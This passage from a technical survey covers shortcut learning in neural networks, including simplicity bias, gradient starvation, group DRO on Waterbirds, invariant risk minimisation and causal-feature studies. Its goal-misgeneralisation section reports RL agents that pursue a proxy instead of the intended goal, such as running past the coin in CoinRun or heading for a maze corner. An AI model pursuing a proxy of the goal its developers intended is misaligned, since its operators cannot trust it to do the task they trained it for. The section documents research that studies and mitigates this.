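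A plain feedforward network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer all consistently followed colour over ten random initialisations. The ResNet-20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the set of predictive cues, size took its place. On photographs of faces, the order was ethnicity, gender, age, though none of the three fully explained the networks' answers.

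To explain the order, they looked for the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn each cue. About 1,200 parameters were enough for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, while even 273,000 were too few for orientation. They argue that far more settings of a network's parameters implement simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. In support of this, networks that started training near a shape, size or orientation rule tended to drift to colour, while those that started near a colour rule stayed with colour. However, this measure of simplicity depends on the kind of network. The results show that networks prefer cues that small networks of the same family can learn, and these cues need not be simple in any other sense.

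### Gradient starvation

Examples contribute less to the gradient as the model fits them. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features therefore leave too little gradient for the network to learn rarer ones properly. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first would weaken the fully trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in an idealised wide network trained with cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning roughly that the same examples contain both.

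The simplest demonstration by Pezeshki and colleagues used two classes of points arranged as interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlapped slightly from left to right, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary very close to the points and ignored the vertical position. Longer training did not change this, and neither did several standard regularisation methods or a different optimiser.

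Pezeshki and colleagues also repeat a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book and then learns nothing more from the positions, although they contain all the information needed to learn chess. They see the problem as the network's subsequent failure to learn chess, rather than its learning to follow the arrows.

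One test on images of handwritten digits is weaker evidence for gradient starvation than it looks, because colour predicted the training labels better than the digits' shapes did. Networks had to sort the digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), and the digit's colour agreed with the label in 80% of the training images from one source and 90% of those from another. With ordinary training, accuracy was 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on test images in which colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A quarter of the labels were wrong by design, so even a network that recognised every digit would score only 75%.

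Pezeshki and colleagues' test on photographs of celebrities doesn't have this problem. The network had to tell blond hair from dark, and only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% for blond men. The researchers then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on the network's outputs, which restrains its confidence so that examples it already fits continue to influence training. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 83.2%, while the average fell to 91.6%. The theory predicts this gain in the worst group, but the researchers also tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, which may explain part of it.

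Gradient starvation can also help. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that if the dominant cue still works on new data, ignoring the weaker cues protects the network from overfitting to them.

### Predictivity and availability

In the two-weight model, how often a cue is right (α) and how large it is (β_s) both affect the first step. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They generated data with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was right at most 90% of the time, and made the shortcut more available by making it larger. They measured each network's bias toward the shortcut by comparing its reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, which may use both cues.

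When the two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. If the size difference was great enough, they relied more on this shortcut even when it was less predictive, for example when it was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large as the other cue. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the larger cue. The bias also appeared at a less extreme size ratio, when a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger of two coloured objects in a picture, although that object was less predictive and only 4 times the size of the other.

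This may explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, the networks were more sensitive to the background than its power to predict the label justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings.

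They also proved that availability does not bias a linear network. This need not contradict the two-weight model, because the theorem describes only the end of training in an idealised network. In the two-weight model with α below 1, the non-causal cue eventually contributes β_s·w_s = ½ ln(α/(1 − α)) to the margin. The cue's size, β_s, affects how long the minority examples stay wrong but not this final contribution. When α = 1, size has a permanent effect, because the data don't determine which cue to use.

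Hermann and colleagues derived a lasting bias in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. When two cues are equally predictive, the bias always favours the more available one. The theorem establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size, because the first difference between the cues appears only in a ninth derivative. The experiments are better evidence of its size.

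A shortcut's availability is not always easy to separate in practice from its correlation with the true label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), measured availability rose with that correlation. The measure could also miss a shortcut if the network learned another one first.

### A proof for a rule that needs two inputs

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a shortcut can keep a nonlinear network from learning the true rule. The proof follows the network through training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a batch of examples at each step.

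Each input in this setting is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious cue, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. The rest are noise. All the numbers have the same magnitude, so the spurious cue is easier to learn only because it is simpler, requiring one number instead of two.

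The network has one fully connected hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output. It trains on the logistic loss with fresh examples at every step, so it cannot memorise the exceptions. Margalit Glasgow had shown earlier that such a network can learn XOR when there is no spurious cue, using a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases. At the start, a neuron's weight on the spurious cue may have the opposite sign to its output weight, which pushes the answer the wrong way. A very short first phase corrects these signs. In the second phase, also short, the weights on the spurious cue grow exponentially because each step adds an amount proportional to their current size. The weights for XOR grow at a similar percentage rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network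 answers almost entirely by the spurious cue.

The last phase takes up most of training. The majority examples now have large margins, so they contribute less to the gradient and the spurious weights grow more slowly. This also slows the XOR weights, whose growth rate falls exponentially as the average margin increases. In the earlier phases, XOR learning only lagged behind learning of the spurious cue, but now the model's success with that cue suppresses it.

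According to the theorem, as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on minority examples after about as many steps as XOR alone would need. The total amount of data is either about what would suffice for XOR alone or much more, depending on the size of the initial weights. The network would have learned the true rule from the same data without the third number, so it does not fail for lack of data about that rule.

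This holds only if the share of minority examples, λ, shrinks toward zero faster than 1/log d as d grows. The proof needs this condition only for the last phase, to ensure that the spurious weights never stop growing. The theorem also covers only a limited number of steps and leaves open what would happen with much longer training.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's preliminary results suggest that when minority examples make up a constant share λ of the training data, the spurious weights stop growing once the average margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ). This is the same log-odds that fixed the final weight in the two-weight model. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, the spurious weights then shrank, the suppression eased, and several neurons learned XOR around step 500. Some neurons specialised in XOR, while others kept the spurious cue.

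They also analysed a single idealised neuron, in which XOR, the true rule, always eventually overtakes the spurious cue. While XOR is catching up, its weight grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. The rate is 0.28 when λ is 5% and 0.09 when it is 1%, so making exceptions five times rarer slows the growth about threefold. There is still no proof for whole networks with constant λ.

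### When more data ends a shortcut, and when it starts one

In the invented example of cows and grass, the share of contradicting photographs decided which rule scored higher, and the size of the collection made no difference. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that size matters too. They start from the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples in as few bits as possible, one can send a rule and then the corrections it needs. The best rule minimises

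cost = (bits to describe the rule) + N × (extra bits per example because the rule predicts imperfectly)

The first term, the length of the rule's description, is fixed, while the second, the length of the corrections, grows with the amount of data, N. A simple shortcut therefore gives the shorter total when N is small. A complex rule that predicts better gives the shorter total once N is large enough that the reduction in corrections outweighs the longer description.

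Suppose a causal rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut that is right 95% of the time. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the causal rule gives a shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, corrections take about 0.08 bits per example, and the causal rule needs about 12,400 examples to give the shorter description. If the shortcut is never wrong in training, its description remains shorter however many examples there are.

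More training data can also increase a network's reliance on shortcuts. For instance, hospital marks in X-rays might be so faint and varied that a network needs many images to learn them. With few images, the network might rely on signs of disease instead. If knowing the hospital improves prediction, a network trained on more images from the same hospitals would also use the marks, and would become less reliable at other hospitals.

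Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on handwritten digits. The digit's shape was the causal cue, its colour was a simple spurious cue, and a watermark at the edge of the picture was a complex spurious cue, because networks had to learn many different patterns to use it. They estimated each cue's description length from the extra errors a network makes while still learning it. When the spurious cue was colour, networks relied on colour with little data and on shape with more. When the spurious cue was the watermark, reliance on shape peaked at a medium amount of data and then fell as the networks learned the watermarks.

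Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched from one cue to another gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of cues, which is unlikely in most real tasks.

The theory also describes an ideal compressor, which gradient descent may not be. Shah and colleagues' networks had enough data to learn the seven-band cues perfectly and still used the 95% cue. Perhaps an ideal compressor would have needed even more data before switching, or perhaps the networks failed to learn a rule that would already have compressed the data better. Their experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

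### Networks with equal scores

Training also involves choices unrelated to the data, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. They distinguish this from cases in which a model needs a spurious cue to get the best score, such as a skin-cancer classifier that uses the ink doctors draw around suspicious spots. In those cases, every well-trained model should have the same defect. When training is underspecified, some of the models may be free of it, but their held-out scores are too similar to identify which.

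D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example comes from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.4 per day and D = 5 days, and also if β = 0.3 and D = 10. Both pairs of values fit early case counts equally well, but each infected person initially infects two others with the first pair and three with the second, so the epidemics end up very different in size. When they simulated such forecasts, the predicted peak could differ by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D from which the fitting started.

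Neighbouring genetic variants are so strongly correlated that a model can use any one of a cluster to predict a trait, whether or not that variant causes it. D'Amour and colleagues used real genetic data to build 1,000 models that predicted pressure inside the eye, varying which variants represented the clusters. The models did about equally well on new British participants, who resembled the training group. Their performance varied much more on non-British participants, and the rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

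D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of just 0.11 points, but performance under distribution shift varied substantially. Scimeca and colleagues, however, found that networks relied on colour from every random start. The two results are compatible if chance matters mainly when competing cues are about equally easy to learn, since colour was much easier to learn than the other cues in Scimeca and colleagues' study.

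Choosing the trained model with the best held-out score therefore does little to remove a shortcut that gradient descent has adopted. Among the 1,000 genetic models, the one built with the standard method for choosing variants did slightly better than the rest on British participants, but no better on non-British participants.

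## What training data must contain to remove a shortcut

Removing a shortcut usually requires training cases that penalize relying on it. Computer games are convenient for measuring how many such cases are needed, because an experimenter can generate new levels and set the exact share in which a correlation fails to hold.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly instead, the agents still handled the obstacles well but usually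 ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but it uses them to reach the wrong place.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that ignored the screen and switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it learned to seek the coin, since the small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

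Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates at the wall. Apparently the critic had learned to value being at the wall in place of the coin, while the part that chooses actions had learned to keep moving right.

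They then trained new agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Altering just 2% of levels made agents run past the coin much less often, and altering more levels reduced this further. At 2%, the training penalty for ignoring the coin was tiny. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of the altered levels, it misses the reward in fewer than 1% of all training levels.

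Having the shortcut conflict with the intended goal in 2% of the training data isn't always enough to remove it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games in which a mouse could usually do well by pursuing a substitute for the intended goal. They varied the share of training levels in which the two goals conflict, from 0.001% to 10%.

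| Intended goal | Substitute | Share of conflicting levels that standard training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Memorised exceptions can't explain these thresholds, because training generated new levels throughout. A theorem in the paper gives a simpler reason why rare exceptions may fail to remove the shortcut. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the substitute conflicts with the intended goal in a share α of levels. An agent that always pursues the substitute has an average score at most α below the best possible. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best average score, and α is no larger than ε, training can produce this agent. The theorem doesn't give the probability of that outcome.

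How the training data contradicts the shortcut also matters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the training coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere. When Langosco and colleagues spread cheese over a region in the upper right of a maze, however, the agent kept using location until the region was quite large. Perhaps heading for the corner still brought the agent near the cheese, whereas an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level overshoots the coin.

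### Training more on the exceptions

If exceptions are rare, a developer can have the agent practise them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with regret, the best score anyone could get in a level minus the score the agent gets:

regret(agent, level) = best possible score in the level − agent's score in the level

Regret is the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. A second program, the adversary, searches for high-regret levels and adds them to the training mix, so the agent sees more levels with the cheese outside the corner until it learns to go to the cheese. The researchers proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable also scores within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available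 levels.

In the corner game, when 1% of levels conflicted, every version of this method worked and standard training failed. The most flexible adversary, given the exact best score for each maze, succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. But those scores came from a maze-solving program that someone had to write. When the same adversary had to estimate the best scores from the agent's own past results, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. The agent hardly ever did well by chance in that game's rare conflicting levels, so the adversary had no evidence that a better score was possible. When no levels conflicted, the adversary had no exceptions to replay, and the method worked only if the adversary could edit levels in ways that created conflicts.

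### Waterbirds and the worst group

A collection of photographs has a fixed number of exceptions to a shortcut, and a large network can memorise them. The standard test case is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cut out of one photograph collection and pasted onto land and water backgrounds from another. The training set has 4,795 images.

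| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background predicts the label for 95% of the images. A ResNet-50 with standard training classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images from the same mix, its accuracy was 97.3% overall, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of the worst group instead of the average loss over all images. With groups g, each containing n_g training examples, it looks for parameters θ that achieve

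min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) × (sum of the losses of the examples in g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it when the group's loss is high. Someone has to label the background of every training image, but the network never receives that label.

This change of objective is not enough by itself. A network that has memorised every training image has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has almost nothing to correct, even though the network's accuracy on new images from the worst group is still poor. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorisation harder, either by penalising large weights much more strongly or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples for Waterbirds, CelebA (the celebrity photographs in which few men are blond), and MultiNLI, with its sentences grouped by label and negation.

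| Data and training settings | Standard objective | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

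Making memorisation harder without changing the objective lowered worst-group accuracy in both image tasks. A network that can't fit every image gets some wrong, and the average loss is lowest when those are the rare ones. With the strong penalty, the standard network got 35.7% of the worst group's training images right. Group DRO with the same penalty got 97.5% right and mostly kept that accuracy on new images. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was up to 3 points below that of the standard objective.

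Even so, 56 images are few to learn from. Under the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on waterbirds on land was 15.4 points lower for new images than for training images, while the drop in the largest group was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant the developer tunes. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training puts more weight on fitting the small group.

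*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models only on images of waterbirds on land. Group DRO scored 90.6% when its training data included 56 labelled images of this group and 61.4% when it didn't. Without them, no training image contradicts the rule that a bird on land is a landbird. The researchers' own method received the 56 images without labels and scored 87.3%, or 83.3% when the researchers tuned it without any labelled examples from the group. Every bird in this test is a waterbird, so a model that always answered "waterbird" would score 100%. The result is convincing only if accuracy on landbirds stays high too.

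### Retraining the last layer

A network that classifies birds by their background may still have learned to recognise the birds themselves. Its last layer combines the features that earlier layers compute, much as the two-weight model combines its two cues, and it may give the bird's features too little weight.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tests this idea. A developer first trains a network in the standard way, so it learns the shortcut, then freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on a small set of examples in which all groups are equally common. If worst-group accuracy rises substantially, the frozen layers must already have contained the information that distinguishes the birds.

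The two-weight model shows why balanced data help. In a balanced set, the non-causal cue agrees with the label half the time (α = 0.5), so its weight is zero after the first step and at the end of training, and the model learns to use only the causal cue.

Hermann and colleagues found independent evidence of such hidden information when a simple classifier could identify the shape of objects from a frozen AlexNet that usually classified them by texture. But retraining the last layer can't supply a feature that the earlier layers never computed. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof describes such a case, in which success with the spurious cue stops the network from learning the true rule. Networks for Waterbirds are usually pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they may have learned to recognise birds from ImageNet rather than from the 4,795 pasted images. Retraining the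 last layer may well work less well on a task for which no such pretraining exists.

### Editing examples in pairs

People can write exceptions instead of collecting natural ones. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) analyses a method in which editors receive a text with its label and change it just enough for the opposite label to apply. An editor might turn a negative review of a horror film into a positive one, but has to leave the word "horror" unchanged.

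In the original film reviews, "horror" was among the words that a simple classifier treated as most negative, and "romance" among the most positive. After editing, each horror review has a partner with the opposite label that also contains "horror", so the word no longer predicts the label. Classifiers trained on both versions gave such words little weight. They also did better on tweets and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, where film genres seldom matter but words like "awful" still express a negative opinion.

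Kaushik and colleagues explain with a linear model why a classifier would use "horror" in the first place. Suppose a causal cue and a non-causal cue share a common cause, only the causal one affects the outcome, and each source of variation has a variance of 1. If the model receives both cues exactly, the best weights are 1 for the causal cue and 0 for the other. If the causal cue reaches the model with added noise of variance v, the best weights are

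causal cue: 3/(3 + 2v)  non-causal cue: v/(3 + 2v)

With v = 1 these weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The non-causal cue is now useful because it helps estimate the true value of the causal cue, which the model measures imprecisely. A network that measures sentiment imperfectly may use a non-causal cue for much the same reason. More data of the same kind would not change these weights, but edited pairs would, because they remove the correlation between the non-causal cue and the outcome.

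To check this account, the researchers replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing the words people had identified as deciding the label lowered a simple classifier's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 29 points on Yelp. Replacing the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp. Much of what the classifier had learned from the other words evidently helped only with film reviews.

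Classifiers trained on human-edited reviews were 5 to 16 points more accurate on Amazon reviews than classifiers trained on reviews that a program had rewritten to reverse the sentiment, and the gains on Yelp were similar. But human editors may reuse the same few phrases and so create new artifacts, as the crowdworkers who wrote SNLI did.

With images, it is often easier to change the non-causal cue while keeping the label. In *Invariance Pair Guidance*, Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) used a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training image. They added 124 pairs of images, each showing the same bird on land and on water. Each training step first reduces the difference between the network's internal responses to the two images in a pair, then trains on the ordinary task. If the network's predictions still differ for too many pairs, the ordinary step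 becomes smaller.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 37.9% to 86.3%, and 40 pairs were enough to reach 83.9%. Sagawa and colleagues achieved about the same with 240 natural exceptions and a background label for every image, but the comparison is rough because the two training sets differ.

The method worked less well on CelebA, where the researchers used an image generator to change the sex of the person in a portrait while keeping the hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. Changing the background behind a bird leaves the bird itself unchanged, but a generator that changes a person's sex often also changes the hairstyle and adds artifacts. Training on these pairs then also teaches the network to ignore features it may need.

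### Several environments

Labelling every background or editing pairs takes a lot of work, and often the only extra information available is where each example came from, such as a particular hospital or camera. In 2019 Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which uses this information to look for cues whose relation to the answer is the same in every source.

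In the cow example, suppose grass gives the right label for 99% of the photographs from one region and 85% of those from another, while shape is right for 90% in both. With equal numbers of photographs from each region, grass is right 92% of the time overall, so standard training tends to favor it. But a classifier that uses only grass should be 99% confident in one region and 85% confident in the other, so no single grass classifier can be best in both. IRM looks for an internal representation on which the same linear classifier is best in every environment, which rules out grass but allows shape.

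ColoredMNIST, the set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but misleads at test time, was a standard early benchmark for IRM. Surner and colleagues collected figures from earlier work in which standard training scored 16.1% and IRM scored 66.9%, not far below the 73.1% of a network given the digits in grey.

IRM did much worse in a broader test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a test suite called DomainBed and used it to compare nine methods on seven image collections, training 45,900 networks and holding back one environment for testing each time. Standard training, with a modern network and strong augmentation, averaged 67.0% accuracy, and IRM averaged 66.0%. No method beat standard training by more than one point on average, whichever way the training settings were chosen.

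Their results for ColoredMNIST suggest one reason. When they chose the settings by accuracy on held-out images from the *training* environments, IRM averaged 51.8% and standard training 52.0%. When they chose by accuracy in the test environment, IRM averaged 70.2% and standard training 58.5%. IRM could evidently find a better rule, but selecting by in-distribution accuracy favours settings that keep the colour cue. A developer who has no data from the new environment can't select settings by accuracy there.

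DomainBed doesn't show that standard training removes shortcuts as well as any other method. In several of its datasets, the environments differ in style, such as photographs and cartoons, so a method can fail for reasons that have little to do with a spurious cue. Its version of group DRO also used only environment labels, not labels for groups like waterbirds on land, so that method's 65.5% average doesn't contradict Sagawa and colleagues' results.

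IRM also has limits that tuning can't remove. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in 2020 that, in a linear model, IRM can still use spurious cues unless there are more training environments than independent ways those cues vary. They also showed that, with nonlinear features, it can learn a rule that looks invariant in training but fails much like standard training when new data differ enough from the training data.

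### When the environments are too alike

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, worked out how much the environments have to differ. In their main model, one part of the input has the same relation to the answer Y in every environment. The spurious part in environment e is μ_e × Y plus noise, where μ_e measures how strongly that part follows the answer. γ measures how much this relation varies between environments.

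If μ_e is the same in every environment, γ is zero and no amount of data can identify the right rule. The environments are then parts of one large sample, and nothing distinguishes the spurious cue from a causal one. In the cow example, if grass predicted the label correctly 92% of the time in both regions, its relation to the label would look as stable as shape's.

When γ is above zero, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

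k(d − k) / (E × γ²)

where E is the number of environments, d the number of dimensions of the input and k the number that belong to the invariant part. Multiplying by E gives the total number of examples, which is proportional to k(d − k)/γ². Doubling γ therefore cuts the total to a quarter, but doubling the number of equally varied environments leaves it unchanged. A few very different hospitals can be more useful than many similar ones.

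The number of environments still matters when there are several spurious cues, because each has to vary separately. Suppose grass follows the label "cow" with strength 3 in one region and 2 in another, while fences follow it with strength 2 in the first and 3 in the second. Each cue varies, but their sum is 5 in both regions and so looks stable. A third region where both have strength 2 would show that the sum also varies, since it would be 4 there. In general, Zhou and colleagues' condition for guaranteeing recovery requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, though fewer can be enough if the cues vary in a simpler way.

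Even when the data are sufficient, finding the right rule may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which the invariant cue is a combination of a few inputs hidden among many. An exhaustive search could find it from a moderate amount of data, but the number of combinations grows rapidly, from 4,845 for 4 inputs out of 20 to about 186 billion for 8 out of 100. They prove that any fast method for solving these problems would also solve a related search problem that they assume to be hard. Because the proof depends on that assumption and concerns the worst case, it is weak evidence about how hard Waterbirds is. In their simulations with 20 inputs, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method.

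They also tested a version of ColoredMNIST with moderate variation between environments (γ = 0.4). The table gives accuracy on out-of-distribution images.

| Method | 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in grey | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Colour suppressed during training | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Standard training | 69.0% | 90.0% |

With 500 images, IRM was 10 points behind a network trained without colour, and with 2,000 it was 2 points behind. With more data, standard training also nearly matched that network.

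Variation between the environments mattered more than the choice of method. When γ rose from 0 to 0.8, worst-group accuracy rose from 54% to 76% with standard training and from 61% to 84% with IRM. Switching from standard training to IRM added only 7 points at γ = 0 and 8 points at γ = 0.8. The theory doesn't explain IRM's advantage at γ = 0, where the environments didn't differ, so its penalty may also help in some other way.

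Zhou and colleagues report similar gains on CelebA and Waterbirds, but these are weaker evidence for the theory because any method should do better once the cue stops predicting the label. On these datasets, their "high diversity" setting removed the shared correlation between cue and label, while their "low diversity" setting kept it strong.

### Cues that nobody has varied

The best recent results still depend on someone having identified the cue. In Surner and colleagues' comparison on CelebA, a method called DKT, which uses labels for both hair colour and sex, had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 92.3%, with an average accuracy of 94.6%. The best method without such labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.7%. JTT, which trains one network, gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong, and trains again, reached 81.1% without anyone naming the cue. However, it needs training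 examples that contradict the cue, because otherwise the first network's mistakes don't reveal its reliance on that cue.

None of these methods removes a cue that always accompanies the answer and that nobody has thought of. Group DRO has no group for it, editors have no reason to change it, and it looks as stable across environments as the true cause. Fine-tuning on SpuriVerse may be an exception, since it helped with misleading cues that were absent from the fine-tuning data, but the models may only have learned to avoid the obvious answer.

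Another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes shows how one cue can remain after training has removed another. The agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a different place each time, so it couldn't rely on location. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Every target in training had been both yellow and a line, so the reward had never depended on which of the two the agent followed.

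## When non-causal cues stay reliable, and when agents need causes

Training a model to ignore a non-causal cue usually lowers its accuracy wherever the cue still works, so it is worthwhile only if the cue is likely to fail where people will use the model. Many researchers expect non-causal cues to fail more often than causal ones because they assume causal mechanisms are stable. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks and found none that supported it.

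### Sixteen tasks about people

The tasks included predicting income, unemployment, voting and deaths in hospital. They used tabular data, in which each row is typically a person and each column is a feature such as age or occupation. Each dataset was divided into domains, such as racial groups, so the researchers could train models in some domains and test them in others.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A broader "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the outcome, including some that the outcome affects in turn. They called features that are clearly effects of the outcome anti-causal.

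One task was to predict whether a person had a diabetes diagnosis, using 25 features from a health survey. Only four counted as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was classed as arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. The six anti-causal features included high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy because their treatment is expensive. A model limited to the causal features can therefore use former smoking, but not obesity or heart disease.

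For each set of features, the researchers trained many kinds of model, about 42,000 models in all, and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, the models using every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new ones. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using the causal features came last.

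The margin of error matters because some of the differences were very small. On diabetes, every set of features gave roughly 82% to 84% accuracy in the new domain, as did always answering "no diabetes". The differences were much larger for income and voting.

Models trained on only the causal features often learned very little. In 7 of the 16 tasks, they essentially gave everyone the most common label. They also did this when predicting deaths in hospital, the one task where accuracy dropped less between domains with the causal features than with all of them. A shift in the features doesn't change the predictions of a model that gives everyone the same label, but such a model is of little use. Only 5 of the 7,491 features in the hospital task counted as causal, so the models being compared also differed greatly in how much information they had.

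The results from the five tasks with anti-causal features are more telling. By themselves, these features predicted no better than always guessing the most common label in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new domains. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks. If they were shortcuts that failed in new domains, adding them should have lowered accuracy there.

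Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to see whether mistakes in their sorting of features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added others, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. The only clear exception was a task predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where removing the feature for the skill tested improved accuracy in new domains. But that skill is almost certainly a cause of the student's success, so the exception doesn't favour causal features either.

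Methods designed to find causal structure did no better. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms meant to infer causes from data usually returned none, and one listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

Nastl and Hardt point out that these results don't contradict the theory behind causal prediction. The theory assumes that the model has every direct cause of the outcome, that these causes produce the outcome in the same way everywhere, and that the features may change by any amount. Under those assumptions, a model based on the causes has the lowest worst-case error. If the changes are mild, a model that also uses non-causal features can do better. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only after a strong shift.

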